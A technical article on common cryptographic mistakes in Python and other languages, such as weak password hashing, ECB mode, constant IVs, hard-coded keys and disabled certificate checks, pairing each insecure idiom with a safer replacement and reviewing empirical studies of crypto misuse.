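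PBKDF2 with SHA-1 protects passwords far better than one call to SHA-256, even though SHA-1's collision resistance is broken, because PBKDF2 uses a salt and repeats the hash many times to slow down each guess. According to Gupta, OWASP still lists it for legacy systems, at 1,400,000 iterations.

A fast hash is also harmless when the secret is random. A website that stores reset tokens from `secrets.token_hex(16)` can hash each with a single SHA-256 call and no salt, because searching 2¹²⁸ possibilities is infeasible. An analyser or LLM judge that flags every fast hash of a secret would produce a false positive here.

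### When MD5 and SHA-1 are harmless

Many programs use MD5 where nobody would gain from a collision. A photo organiser might use it to find duplicate pictures, or a build tool to detect which files have changed. Since Python 3.9, code can mark such uses by passing `usedforsecurity=False` to `hashlib.md5()`.

```python
fingerprint = hashlib.md5(data, usedforsecurity=False).hexdigest()
```

Setting `usedforsecurity=False` does not change the hash. It allows the call on restricted systems that otherwise block MD5, and reviewers and analysers can read it as a statement that the hash is not used for security. But a programmer can also add it to a line that hashes passwords, which removes a warning without changing how the code runs.

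Checksums are harder to judge. MD5 will detect a file damaged by a faulty disk, but code should not rely on it to check that a file from a stranger is the one somebody approved, because the stranger may have prepared two files with the same hash.

### How many repetitions

As of November 2026, OWASP recommended at least 600,000 iterations for PBKDF2 with SHA-256, according to Gupta, and Whited's draft has the same number. OWASP recommends 220,000 for SHA-512. The counts differ because the two hash functions run at different speeds on attackers' hardware.

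NIST's current rules set no minimum number of repetitions. They require a salt and a suitable password hashing scheme, whose cost factor should be as high as practical and rise over time. For an approved scheme, they refer to SP 800-132, a December 2010 publication that, as Gupta points out, recommends a minimum of only 1,000 repetitions. NIST (2023) decided to revise that publication and approve an additional function that needs a lot of memory, but had not begun a draft when it announced the decision. A programmer looking for NIST's minimum may therefore find one that is 600 times too low. The documentation for AQtive Guard, a security company's product, attributes a minimum of 10,000 to NIST, which is also far below current advice.

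Repetition counts go out of date but stay in code. *Modify default rounds for password_pbkdf2_default_rounds to match OSWAP* (rouilj, 2022) reports that Roundup, an issue tracker written in Python, used 10,000 repetitions of SHA-1 when OWASP recommended 720,000. Raising the default did not strengthen the hashes already in users' databases. A program can replace those only when it next receives the password, usually at login, so it should store the repetition count beside each hash.

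Python's documentation used to suggest 100,000 repetitions of SHA-256. Volochii (2022), in *bpo-42982*, replaced the figure with less specific wording because the number was too big for some applications and "woefully small for others". The page now says that, as of 2022, people suggest hundreds of thousands. Its example uses 500,000, slightly below OWASP's minimum, and a constant salt built from the words `bad salt`. Those words mark the salt as unsafe, but the example still runs if someone copies it unchanged.

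### PBKDF2 and scrypt in Python

The standard library has two suitable functions, `hashlib.pbkdf2_hmac` and `hashlib.scrypt`. This version uses scrypt.

```python
import hashlib, hmac, os

def derive(password, salt):
    return hashlib.scrypt(password.encode(), salt=salt,
                          n=2**17, r=8, p=1,
                          maxmem=2**28, dklen=32)

def hash_password(password):
    salt = os.urandom(16)
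    return salt, derive(password, salt)

def check_password(password, salt, stored):
    return hmac.compare_digest(derive(password, salt), stored)
```

The program stores both the salt and the derived key. To use PBKDF2 instead, the body of `derive` becomes

```python
    return hashlib.pbkdf2_hmac("sha256", password.encode(), salt, 600_000)
```

PBKDF2 needs hardly any memory, so a graphics card with thousands of small processors can test thousands of guesses at once. scrypt is memory-hard, meaning each guess needs a large block of memory as well as computing time. The block is roughly 128 × `n` × `r` bytes, or 128 MiB with these settings, so a graphics card with 24 GiB of memory has room for at most 192 guesses at a time. The website needs the same amount for each login, so 50 simultaneous logins would take 6.25 GiB. Gupta reports that OWASP considers `n=2**16` with `p=2`, which needs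 half the memory, equally strong.

The `maxmem` argument of `hashlib.scrypt` is easy to miss, but a call with the recommended `n=2**17` fails without it because OpenSSL, the underlying library, allows only 32 MiB by default. With `r=8`, the largest power of two that works under that limit is 2¹⁴, so someone who lowers `n` until the error goes away will end up with an eighth of the recommended value.

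PBKDF2 computes each block of output separately. Requesting 64 bytes with SHA-256 therefore doubles the website's work but not an attacker's, because an attacker needs only the first 32 bytes to check a guess. OWASP's *Using Rfc2898DeriveBytes for PBK2DF* advises against requesting more output than the hash function produces. In Python, leaving out `dklen` gives the right length.

NIST recommends a further step that uses a secret key, which the website keeps apart from the password database, preferably in protected hardware. A thief who has only the database then cannot test guesses.

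### Argon2

Whited recommends Argon2 for all new password storage. Argon2 won a public competition for password hashing functions in 2015, and IETF's *RFC 9106* specifies it as a memory-hard function with one primary variant, Argon2id. Python's standard library does not include Argon2, so programmers need an outside package such as `argon2-cffi`. The *Cryptographic Services* chapter of the Python 3.14 documentation lists only `hashlib`, `hmac` and `secrets`, and the 3.15 page for `hashlib` still has no Argon2 function.

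```python
from argon2 import PasswordHasher

stored = PasswordHasher().hash(password)
```

The package generates the salt and returns one string that contains the salt, the settings and the hash, so the settings can change later without breaking old accounts.

Experts disagree widely about Argon2 settings. One of OWASP's minimum configurations uses 19 MiB of memory and two passes, which Gupta timed at 71 milliseconds on a 2019 laptop processor. Whited's draft sets the minimum at 2 GiB, over 100 times as much memory. Gupta timed a different 2 GiB configuration at 2.5 seconds on about three processor cores, ten times the 0.25 seconds Whited considers acceptable for a login. Few busy websites could follow the draft's Argon2 table as written.

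PBKDF2 remains the choice for organisations that must follow FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Argon2id is better for everyone else, and scrypt is a good second choice when a project can't add a package.

### Comparing secrets with ==

After computing an authentication code, a program has to compare it with the one it received, and `==` gives the correct answer.

```python
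if received_tag == expected_tag:                       # insecure idiom
if hmac.compare_digest(received_tag, expected_tag):    # safe replacement
```

When comparing secrets, `==` can stop at the first mismatch, so a guess that starts correctly may take very slightly longer to reject than one that is wrong from the first byte. Someone who can measure the difference in time learns whether part of a guess was right.

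`compare_digest` combines the differences between all the pairs of bytes and checks the result only at the end, so it does not stop at the first mismatch. According to Python's *hmac* documentation, timing could theoretically reveal the lengths and types of the two values, but not their contents. The length of a SHA-256 tag is already public.

The function accepts either two byte strings or two text strings, and text may contain only ASCII characters. If a visitor submits a token containing `é`, the call raises an error instead of returning `False`, so it is safer to encode both values to bytes first.

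In most web applications, the practical danger of comparing secrets with `==` is probably small. Suppose one matching byte changes the time by a nanosecond and network delays vary by 100 microseconds, which is 100,000 times as much. Averaging reduces random variation only by the square root of the number of measurements, so the signal would equal the noise after about 10¹⁰ requests. At 1,000 requests per second, that would take about 116 days for a single comparison. The C routine underneath `==` also often compares eight or more bytes at once, which hides most of the positions where a difference could show.

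The estimate drops sharply when the attacker is close. If response times vary by one microsecond, as they might between programs on the same machine, a million requests would be enough, which would take about 17 minutes. Long-lived secrets such as API keys are more exposed than reset tokens that expire within an hour, and limiting failed attempts helps in every case.

Stored password hashes are less exposed to timing attacks than tokens, because an attacker who doesn't know the salt can't choose a password whose hash starts with a particular prefix. Whited still requires a constant-time comparison for them. That seems right, since `compare_digest` takes only one import and developers don't have to judge whether network noise would hide the timing difference.

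### Hashing a key joined to a message

To authenticate a message, a programmer might join a secret key to it and hash the result.

```python
tag = hashlib.sha256(key + message).hexdigest()        # insecure idiom
tag = hmac.new(key, message, "sha256").hexdigest()     # safe replacement
```

Both lines return 64 hexadecimal digits, and both tags change completely if anyone alters the key or the message. The first line is weak because SHA-256 processes its input in blocks, updating an internal state after each, and returns the final state as the hash. Anyone who has the hash can continue the calculation from there and obtain a valid tag for a longer message that begins with the original one, without knowing the key. This attack is called length extension, and it also affects MD5 and SHA-1.

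HMAC prevents it by hashing twice:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

H is the hash function, K is the key padded to the length of one block, and m is the message. The symbol ⊕ is bitwise XOR, ‖ is concatenation, and ipad and opad are fixed constants. The outer hash hides the inner hash's final state, so an attacker cannot continue hashing from it.

Putting the key last, as in `sha256(message + key)`, stops length extension but makes the tag depend on collision resistance. With MD5, someone who constructs two messages with the same hash can get the same tag for both.

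Some hash functions, including BLAKE2 (also in `hashlib`), are safe with the key in front of the message. BLAKE2 has a keyed mode, `hashlib.blake2b(message, key=key)`, which Python's documentation describes as a faster and simpler replacement for HMAC.

Different messages can have the same HMAC tag if a program joins their parts without a separator. For example, if it authenticates a user number followed directly by an amount, user 1 with amount 23 and user 12 with amount 3 both become `123`. Calling `update` separately for each part doesn't help, because Python concatenates the inputs. A separator that can't occur in either part prevents the ambiguity.

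Older tutorials may call `hmac.new(key, message)` without naming a hash function. Python defaulted to MD5 for such calls until version 3.8, which made the hash argument compulsory. The old call now raises an error.

### Java, JavaScript and PHP

The same idioms exist elsewhere, and the standard libraries contain most of the replacements.

| Task | Java | JavaScript (Node.js) | PHP |
|---|---|---|---|
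| Insecure password hash | `MessageDigest.getInstance("MD5")` | `crypto.createHash("md5")` | `md5($password)` |
| Safer password hash | `SecretKeyFactory` with `PBKDF2WithHmacSHA256` | `crypto.scrypt()` | `password_hash()` and `password_verify()` |
| Comparison of secrets | `MessageDigest.isEqual()` | `crypto.timingSafeEqual()` | `hash_equals()` |
| Authentication code | `Mac.getInstance("HmacSHA256")` | `crypto.createHmac()` | `hash_hmac()` |

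For Java, GÉANT replaces an MD5 password hash with `BCrypt.hashpw(password, BCrypt.gensalt())`. bcrypt is an older password hashing function that Java programmers get from an outside library. It includes a salt and an adjustable work factor, and raising the work factor by one doubles the computation. Gupta measured 94 milliseconds at a work factor of 10, OWASP's minimum, and 394 milliseconds at 12, Whited's minimum for existing systems. Many implementations ignore everything after the first 72 bytes of a password.

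Node.js has the same 32 MiB limit on scrypt as Python, and its default work factor `N` is 2¹⁴, so programmers need to raise both. PHP's `password_hash` is the easiest of these functions to use correctly because it creates the salt and stores the settings itself. But `==` is worse in PHP than elsewhere because it can treat two different hashes as equal. This happens when each hash consists of `0e` followed only by decimal digits, which PHP interprets as zero in scientific notation.

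## Encrypting with weak modes, fixed keys and unchecked certificates

As of version 3.14, Python's standard library can generate tokens, hash passwords and compute authentication codes, but has no general function for encrypting data. A programmer who wants to encrypt a file has to choose an outside package and often starts from an example that already sets the mode, IV and key.

### Python's encryption packages

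For years PyCrypto was the usual choice for encryption in Python. An old edition of Python's manual recommended it to "hardcore cypherpunks" and noted that it did not come with the language. PyCrypto's project page now warns that the package is unmaintained, obsolete and contains security vulnerabilities, and its owner archived the code in January 2022. The page still shows the old usage example below the warning, with the key `This is a key123` and the IV `This is an IV456` written in the source. The Linux distribution Fedora still offers the package in version 43, according to its *python3-crypto* page, with a note telling people to use one of PyCrypto's two successors.

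One successor, PyCryptodome, is a fork of PyCrypto. Its developers kept almost the same interface so that most old programs would run unmodified, and broke compatibility mainly where the old behaviour was a security hazard, as PyCryptodome's *Compatibility with PyCrypto* explains. Both packages normally install under the name `Crypto`, so a reviewer who sees `from Crypto.Cipher import AES` can't tell which one the program uses. This can matter because `AES.new(key)` silently selects the weak ECB mode in PyCrypto but raises an error in PyCryptodome.

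The other successor, `cryptography`, has a new interface. Its project page, pyca/cryptography, describes the goal as a "cryptographic standard library" for Python developers. The package has two layers. The upper one, which the pyca/cryptography welcome page presents first, is a set of ready-made recipes that leave the programmer few choices. The recipe for symmetric encryption is called Fernet. The lower layer contains the individual algorithms in a module named `hazmat`, for hazardous materials. pyca/cryptography's *Symmetric encryption* page warns that this module is full of "land mines, dragons, and dinosaurs with laser guns".

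| | PyCrypto | PyCryptodome | cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | archived in 2022 | maintained | maintained |
| AES with no mode given | ECB | error | error |
| CBC mode with no IV given | error | random IV | error |
| Authenticated encryption | none | GCM and others | Fernet, GCM and others |

PyCrypto handled a missing IV more safely than its documentation described. *Module AES* lists a default IV of all zeroes, but the programmer who asked *why does pycrypto not use the default iv* got an error message instead. The programmer wanted the zeroes to match a Ruby server that had fallen back on them, so a bad default in one system can spread to others that have to exchange data with it.

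### A function with four faults

Suppose a clinic stores one test result per patient as a 16-byte record, such as `result: negative`. It encrypts the records with this function, written for PyCrypto.

```python
from Crypto.Cipher import AES

KEY = b"clinic-backup-01"
IV = b"0123456789abcdef"

def encrypt(record):
    return AES.new(KEY, AES.MODE_ECB, IV).encrypt(record)
```

The function uses ECB mode, a constant IV and a hard-coded key, and it cannot detect changes to the encrypted data. Its output still looks random, and decrypting it with the same settings returns the original record. According to PyCrypto's documentation, the IV is ignored in ECB mode, so the constant IV becomes a problem only if someone replaces ECB with a mode that uses an IV.

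*Python Crypto Misuses in the Wild* (Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2021) gives one-line Python examples of the ECB, IV and key mistakes. None of its six rules covers missing authentication, so a program could satisfy all six and still accept altered data.

### ECB mode

AES by itself encrypts exactly one block of 16 bytes. A mode of operation is a rule for applying it to longer data. Electronic codebook mode (ECB) is the simplest. It encrypts every block separately with the same key:

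Cᵢ = E(K, Pᵢ)

Pᵢ is block number i of the original data, Cᵢ is the corresponding encrypted block, and E is AES with the key K. Equal blocks always encrypt to the same value. If 970 of the clinic's 1,000 patients tested negative, the encrypted column contains only two values, and one of them appears 970 times. Anyone who knows that most tests are negative can read the whole column without the key.

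In longer files, the same weakness appears as patterns. *How not to use symmetric encryption* (Cryptography Engineering, 2011), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, displays an ECB-encrypted program file as a raw image. The image doesn't reveal the program's contents, but its bands show where the program's segments begin and end.

ECB is harmless in a few uses. PyCryptodome's *Classic modes of operation for symmetric block ciphers* explains that counter mode, which is sound, works by encrypting a series of different counter values with ECB. A programmer implementing such a mode may have a legitimate reason to write `AES.MODE_ECB`, but ordinary application code almost never does.

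### A constant IV

Cipher block chaining (CBC) is the replacement that older tutorials usually suggest. It mixes each block with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it:

Cᵢ = E(K, Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁), with C₀ = IV

With CBC, equal blocks within one file encrypt to different values. But changing `MODE_ECB` to `MODE_CBC` in the clinic's function doesn't hide which patients have the same result. Each record is one block long and starts from the same IV, so every `result: negative` still encrypts to the same value. Two longer records would have identical encrypted blocks up to the first block where they differ. A reviewer who searches only for ECB would miss this problem.

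PyCryptodome generates a random IV when the program doesn't supply one, so the safest repair is to delete the constant.

```python
from Crypto.Cipher import AES
from Crypto.Util.Padding import pad

def encrypt(record):
    cipher = AES.new(KEY, AES.MODE_CBC)
    return cipher.iv + cipher.encrypt(pad(record, 16))
```

The program stores the IV in front of the encrypted record. CBC needs an unpredictable IV, so a counter is unsuitable even though it never repeats.

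Reusing an IV is much more damaging in counter mode (CTR), which turns the key and IV into a stream of random-looking bytes and XORs that stream with the message. Two messages encrypted with the same key and IV get the same stream, so someone who knows one message can work out the other, up to the length of the shorter.

*Carelessness versus craftsmanship in cryptography* (2026), a report from the security company Trail of Bits, describes two packages that made this mistake the easy choice. In counter mode, pyaes for Python and aes-js for JavaScript use 1 as the IV if the caller supplies only a key, and the pyaes documentation shows such a call as its normal example. GitHub estimates that nearly 23,000 repositories depend on pyaes and over 700,000 on aes-js, directly or indirectly. Those totals include programs that supply their own IV, and many of the affected programs that Trail of Bits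 found were abandoned or had worse problems. When a user complained about the default in 2022, the developer of aes-js replied that AES is a building block that people need to understand before they use it.

That is true, but few people who copy a three-line example will know that it lacks an argument. One affected program, strongMan, manages connections to private networks and stored its users' private keys this way. Its maintainer, Tobias Brunner, switched to a package with authenticated encryption, gave every entry its own derived key, and wrote scripts to convert existing databases, although he could have kept pyaes and added a fresh IV for each entry.

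### No authentication

CBC with a random IV hides the clinic's records, but someone who can write to the database can still alter them. Flipping a bit of the stored IV flips the same bit in the first block of the message. In counter mode, flipping any bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the message. The characters `1` and `9` differ by one bit, so one flip can turn a payment of 1000 into 9000, and the program decrypts the result without any error.

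Tampering can expose data as well as corrupt it. According to pyca/cryptography's documentation, a lack of authentication leads to a loss of secrecy in many contexts, because an attacker can make a program decrypt bogus messages and observe how it reacts.

Older Python code seldom authenticates encrypted data because the encryption packages it used didn't. PEP 272 defines a common Python interface for these packages, and pep272-encryption's *Discussion* lists ECB, CBC, CFB, OFB and CTR as the modes it requires. None of them protects integrity. Programmers had to add a message authentication code (MAC) themselves, a combination that PyCryptodome's *Modern modes of operation for symmetric block ciphers* calls "not always straightforward, efficient or secure". The usual advice is to encrypt first, compute the MAC over the IV and the encrypted data, and check it before decrypting.

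Authentication also catches programming mistakes. GÉANT's page on AI-generated code has a CBC example that decrypts a message without passing in the IV. PyCryptodome would generate a random one, and the program would return 16 bytes of nonsense followed by the rest of the message intact. An authenticated mode would have reported an error.

### A key in the source file

`KEY = b"clinic-backup-01"` has a valid length for AES, but anyone who can read the source code can decrypt the patients' records. That includes contractors, anyone with an old laptop backup and, if the project becomes public, everyone. Deleting the line later doesn't help, because version control keeps earlier copies. If the clinic's software is a product, all its customers share the same key.

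A readable phrase is also far easier to guess than 16 random bytes. The example on PyCrypto's AES reference page uses a properly random IV but sets the key to `Sixteen byte key`, so readers who copy it get a guessable key.

The program should generate the key once with a CSPRNG and keep it outside the code. GÉANT's C# example replaces the constant with a value read from an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to the program. The Python equivalent is `os.environ["CLINIC_KEY"]`, which raises an error if the variable is not set. Using `os.environ.get("CLINIC_KEY", "changeme")` instead puts a constant key back into the source as the fallback, though programmers sometimes prefer it because it runs even when the variable is not set.

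Environment variables can end up in crash reports, and programs that the process starts inherit them. Larger organisations tend to use a dedicated key-management service instead. With either option, a key that has ever been in the source needs replacing, and the program has to re-encrypt the stored data with the new key.

### Fernet and AES-GCM

With all four faults repaired, the clinic's code looks like this.

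```python
import os
from base64 import b64decode
from cryptography.hazmat.primitives.ciphers.aead import AESGCM

aesgcm = AESGCM(b64decode(os.environ["CLINIC_KEY"]))

def encrypt(record):
    nonce = os.urandom(12)
    return nonce + aesgcm.encrypt(nonce, record, None)

def decrypt(stored):
    return aesgcm.decrypt(stored[:12], stored[12:], None)
```

An administrator creates the key once, with `AESGCM.generate_key(bit_length=256)`, and saves it in Base64. `decrypt` raises an `InvalidTag` error if the stored value has changed or if the key or nonce is wrong.

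Fernet needs less code.

```python
import os
from cryptography.fernet import Fernet

f = Fernet(os.environ["CLINIC_KEY"])      # from Fernet.generate_key()
token = f.encrypt(record)
record = f.decrypt(token)
```

pyca/cryptography's *Fernet (symmetric encryption)* page describes what happens inside. Fernet encrypts with AES in CBC mode under a 128-bit key, takes a new IV from `os.urandom` for every message and protects the result with HMAC. These are the older parts from the previous sections, assembled correctly. The programmer never handles the IV and so can't repeat it.

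| | Fernet | AES-GCM |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the nonce or IV | the package | the programmer |
| Stored size of a 16-byte record | 120 characters | 44 bytes |
| Visible to an onlooker | time of encryption | only what the program stores with it |
| Can tie a record to its context | no | yes |
| Largest message | must fit in memory | about 2 GiB per call |

Both still depend on the programmer to protect the key. Anyone who obtains it can read every message and forge new ones, and if it is lost, the data can't be recovered. Fernet doesn't check how its key was generated, and accepts any 32 bytes in the right encoding, including 32 copies of the letter `a`. To use a password, a program must first pass it through a key derivation function, and the Fernet page suggests at least 1,200,000 iterations of PBKDF2, twice OWASP's minimum for storing passwords. To replace keys, a program can use the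 package's `MultiFernet` class, which encrypts with the newest key in a list and can still decrypt with the older ones.

AES-GCM also requires a fresh nonce for every message. pyca/cryptography's *Authenticated encryption* page repeats "NEVER REUSE A NONCE" at each function. Its warning covers only the messages that share the nonce, but a repeated nonce may also let an outsider forge messages under that key. Random 12-byte nonces are safe for most programs. NIST's standard for GCM limits them to 2³² messages per key, about 4.3 billion, at which point the chance that any two nonces match is roughly 1 in 8.6 billion. A counter is safe only if it never goes back to an earlier value, but it might do so when a program restarts or an administrator restores a server from a backup.

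Where unique nonces are hard to guarantee, the package offers methods that limit the damage from reuse. With AES-SIV, a repeated nonce reveals only whether the same message and accompanying data were encrypted twice, and the authentication tags remain secure. AES-GCM-SIV, which strongMan adopted, has a similar design.

Authenticated encryption alone doesn't stop a person who can write to the clinic's database from copying one patient's encrypted result over another's, and the copy would decrypt without an error. AES-GCM can prevent this if the program replaces `None` with the patient's number as associated data, which is covered by the tag but not encrypted. The person could still restore an older result for the same patient unless the associated data also included a version number.

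Fernet is the better choice for most small programs because it leaves the fewest decisions to the programmer. AES-GCM suits programs that need compact output, associated data or compatibility with other languages.

### Switching off certificate checks

Encrypted connections have an insecure idiom that takes a single argument.

```python
import requests, ssl, urllib.request

requests.get(url, verify=False)                  # insecure idiom

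context = ssl._create_unverified_context()       # insecure idiom
urllib.request.urlopen(url, context=context)
```

`urllib.request` is the standard library's web client, and a context is an object holding the settings for an encrypted connection. Both calls skip the certificate checks, so someone who controls part of the network, such as the owner of a café's wireless router, can pose as the server. The impostor then receives any passwords and access tokens the program sends, and can change the responses, for example by replacing a software update with software of their choice.

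Some code disables only hostname checking, with `context.check_hostname = False`. The program then still requires a valid certificate but accepts one issued for any domain, and anyone with a domain name can get one.

Developers usually add these lines to get rid of an error. Test servers and machines on company networks often have self-signed certificates, which no recognised authority has vouched for. The connection fails until someone installs the right certificate or turns off the check. In the mailing-list discussion of *PEP 476*, Coghlan (2014) noted that most organisations still relied on guarding the edge of their network and so tolerated or even encouraged unchecked connections inside it. Coghlan called this "a really terrible idea" and blamed its popularity on the industry's failure to make security usable. GÉANT adds that test code published online often disables the checks for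 convenience.

The safe replacement is to tell the program which private authority to trust.

```python
requests.get(url, verify="company-ca.pem")

context = ssl.create_default_context(cafile="company-ca.pem")
urllib.request.urlopen(url, context=context)
```

The file contains the certificate of the company's own authority, or of the one test server. Somebody has to obtain it and put it on each machine, so this fix takes more effort than `verify=False`. `requests` normally uses its own list of authorities instead of the operating system's, which often causes confusion. A company certificate that works in the browser may fail in the script, and the developer may conclude that the check is broken.

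`requests` does give feedback. Each unverified call produces a warning, but many examples online silence it with `urllib3.disable_warnings()` on the next line.

### How Python began checking certificates

Until late 2014, Python's standard web clients didn't check certificates, so a program could open an `https` address and get an encrypted connection to whoever answered. In *PEP 476*, Gaynor (2014) proposed adding these checks and reported that many Python users were shocked to learn they were missing. The proposal cites eleven entries in CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities, for applications whose developers had not noticed the missing checks.

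The Python manual's page on `xmlrpc.client`, a module for calling functions on remote servers, used to have a boxed warning that the module did not verify the server's certificate. Python's developers deleted the warning in the commit that turned on certificate verification.

Gaynor's main argument for checking certificates was that people who type `https` expect a secure connection. The obvious objection was that the change would break working programs. Gaynor replied that those connections were already failing silently and that the change would only make the failure visible. Some evidence suggested that people would accept it. The very popular `requests` library already checked certificates, and Twisted, a networking framework, had made the same change with almost no opposition.

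According to a message that Peterson (2014) quotes in the *PEP 476* thread, Guido van Rossum had supported checking certificates by default in the old 2.7 series on the assumption that a programmer could disable the check with one argument to `urlopen`. When he learned that this wasn't yet possible, he wanted 2.7 to wait until it was, but not the new version 3.5. Python's developers added the argument, and versions 2.7.9 and 3.4.3 began checking certificates by default.

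PEP 476 covers only web connections. It excludes email and other protocols because self-signed certificates were far more common there. A program that sends mail should therefore pass `ssl.create_default_context()` to `starttls`.

The change caused trouble on private networks, and Coghlan, Kuska and Lemburg (2015), in *PEP 493*, called it a barrier to adopting the new 2.7 releases, which also contained other fixes. Browsers let a person click through a warning, and curl and wget can skip the check with `--insecure` and `--no-check-certificate`, but Python had no convenient way to turn it off for a whole program. From version 2.7.12, administrators could set `PYTHONHTTPSVERIFY=0` to restore the old behaviour without editing code. This setting removes the check from every connection made through the standard web clients, including those to the public internet, whereas the argument to `urlopen`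 affects only one connection. Coghlan and colleagues did not propose the setting for Python 3.

### Changing a default or adding a safer module

A year after PEP 476, Python's developers faced a similar choice over `random` and decided to add the `secrets` module instead of changing the default. The programmer's intent is clearer in code that connects to an `https` address than in code that calls `random`. Using `https` means the programmer wants a secure connection, so a program that skips the certificate check is nearly always wrong. Programmers use `random.choice` for playlists as well as passwords, and a new default would have burdened many people who were using it correctly.

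Where possible, changing the default also protects people who never hear of a safer module. After the upgrade, every old script and tutorial that used the standard web clients without special settings began checking certificates. But a default has no effect on code that overrides it, and a visible error prompts people to look for a way around it. Some of today's `_create_unverified_context` calls are probably there because PEP 476 made connections with invalid certificates raise an error instead of silently succeeding. That is still an improvement, because reviewers can search for an explicit call, which they couldn't do when the check was missing by default.

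Encryption packages have changed defaults too. PyCryptodome dropped ECB as the default mode, and in 2026 Nixpkgs, a large collection of software packages for Linux and macOS, patched its copy of pyaes to raise an error when a program supplies no IV. Unlike certificate checks, these changes can make existing data unreadable, because encrypted data outlives the program run that created it. After the pyaes patch, a program that relied on the old default IV can't decrypt its existing files until someone writes that IV into the code. The conversion scripts for strongMan solved that problem for one application, but a package maintainer can't do the same for thousands of unknown applications.

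### Java, JavaScript and Go

| Task | Java | JavaScript (Node.js) | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB mode | `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` | `createCipheriv("aes-256-ecb", key, null)` | `block.Encrypt()` in a loop |
| Authenticated encryption | `Cipher.getInstance("AES/GCM/NoPadding")` | `createCipheriv("aes-256-gcm", key, nonce)` | `cipher.NewGCM(block)` |
| Certificate checks off | a `TrustManager` with empty methods | `rejectUnauthorized: false` | `InsecureSkipVerify: true` |
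| Trusting a private authority | a trust store file | the `ca` option | the `RootCAs` field |

Of the three, only Java selects ECB when the programmer names no mode, so searching Java code for "ECB" misses the most common form of the mistake. Wickert and colleagues point out that, by contrast, every definite use of ECB in the Python programs they studied was explicit.

Java's way of disabling certificate checks is also hard to recognise, because no explicit setting turns them off. Java reports a bad certificate by raising an error inside the method `checkServerTrusted`. GÉANT's insecure example leaves that method empty, so it never raises an error and every certificate passes. The fix passes `null` in place of the custom object containing the method, which restores Java's normal checks.

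In Node.js, setting the environment variable `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED=0` disables certificate checks for a whole program, much like Python's old switch. JavaScript inside a web page can't disable them, because the browser makes the connection. But every visitor can see a key written into such a page, even if it is moved to a separate script file.

Go's standard library deliberately omits ECB mode, so a programmer who wants it has to write the loop that encrypts each block. It has a setting to disable certificate checks, but the effect is clear from its name, `InsecureSkipVerify`. Since version 1.24, Go has also offered `cipher.NewGCMWithRandomNonce`, which generates the nonce and stores it with the encrypted data. Programmers who use it only have to manage the key, whereas those using AES-GCM in Python also have to supply a unique nonce for each message.

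## How often programmers make these mistakes, and why they miss them

Code with these idioms runs without errors, so its developers seldom find out that anything is wrong. Researchers have therefore studied these mistakes by searching finished software for a short list of them and by watching programmers attempt cryptographic tasks.

### Android apps

Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013) downloaded 145,095 apps from Google Play between May and July 2012 for *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*. About one in ten used Java's cryptographic functions. The researchers excluded apps that did so only through common add-on libraries, such as those for advertising. Their analyser, CryptoLint, finished checking 11,748 apps and reported at least one mistake in 10,327 of them (88%). More than 3,000 others exceeded its time or memory limits.

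CryptoLint finds each call to a cryptographic function and traces the key, IV or salt back through the compiled program to its source. It reports a mistake if the value depends only on constants. It checks six rules, and the apps most often broke the rule against ECB mode. Of the 7,656 apps that used ECB, 5,656 named only a cipher, as in `Cipher.getInstance("AES")`, and got ECB as Java's default. Apps were more likely to break exactly two rules than exactly one.

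The 88% applies only to apps that use cryptography, and the 10,327 apps with mistakes are about 7% of all the apps the researchers downloaded. An app that doesn't use cryptography can't break any of CryptoLint's rules, even if it protects its users' data badly. The tool also misses ciphers that developers wrote themselves, and it can flag safe code. For example, the login protocol Kerberos uses a constant IV safely because every message begins with a random block.

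### Popular Python projects

Eight years later, Wickert and colleagues applied five of the same rules to Python. They left out the sixth, which forbids constant seeds for a secure random number generator, because the Python packages they studied offer no way to set one. They examined the 895 Python projects with the most stars on GitHub and the packages those projects depend on. Outside test code, only 155 projects used any cryptographic functions the rules cover. Their analyser reported 1,501 misuses in 81 of the 155, or 52%.

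The total of 1,501 counts many misuses more than once. About 93% were in dependencies, and a faulty package's misuses were counted again for every project that used it. Without the repeats, the dependencies contained 290 misuses. Only 12 projects had a misuse in their own code.

The analyser also marked only 85 findings as definite. It analyses one file at a time, so if a function receives its key from another file, the tool can't determine whether that key is constant and reports a potential misuse. The table compares the 85 definite findings with the Android results.

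| Rule | Android apps that broke it | Definite misuses in Python projects |
|---|---|---|
| No ECB mode | 7,656 (65%) | 13 |
| No constant key | 3,644 (31%) | 14 |
| No constant IV in CBC mode | 1,932 (16%) | 8 |
| At least 1,000 repetitions when deriving a key from a password | 1,636 (14%) | 32 |
| No constant seed for a secure generator | 1,629 (14%) | not possible |
| No constant salt | 1,574 (13%) | 18 |

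The 13 definite uses of ECB came from five of the 155 projects (3%). Wickert and colleagues attribute much of the difference from Android to the design of the Python packages. That is plausible, but the 3% excludes potential misuses, and popular open-source projects probably get more review than the average app.

Comparing the Python packages gives better evidence for their explanation. Most of the ECB and IV findings involved M2Crypto, an older wrapper for OpenSSL, and most of the weak password settings involved PyCrypto. Code that used the `cryptography` package had few ECB or IV findings, which the researchers attributed to its Fernet recipe, but many constant keys. PyNaCl, a wrapper for an encryption library with few settings, makes three of the five mistakes impossible, and the researchers found only two constant keys in code that used it. A package can choose the mode and IV for programmers,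 but they still have to decide where to keep the key.

A clean result from this analyser is weak evidence that a project is secure by current standards. A project passes with 1,000 repetitions of a password hash, although OWASP now recommends 600,000. The analyser also has no rules against creating reset tokens with `random.choice`, storing passwords as plain MD5 hashes or switching off certificate checks. The researchers found no misuse in 51 projects for small devices, but some of those projects did their encryption in C, which the tool can't analyse.

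### From misuse to vulnerability

Code can break a rule without being exploitable. Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022), in *To Fix or Not to Fix*, noted that earlier studies had found misuse in 87% to 96% of Android apps that use cryptography, but had not examined whether the findings were valid or how serious they were.

Crylogger is a tool that looks for cryptographic misuse while an app is running. According to Help Net Security's *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities*, Crylogger's developers reverse-engineered 28 of the apps they had tested and confirmed that 14 were vulnerable. Some of the 14 could be attacked only by someone who had already gained extra privileges on the phone. With so few apps, the true share could be well above or below half.

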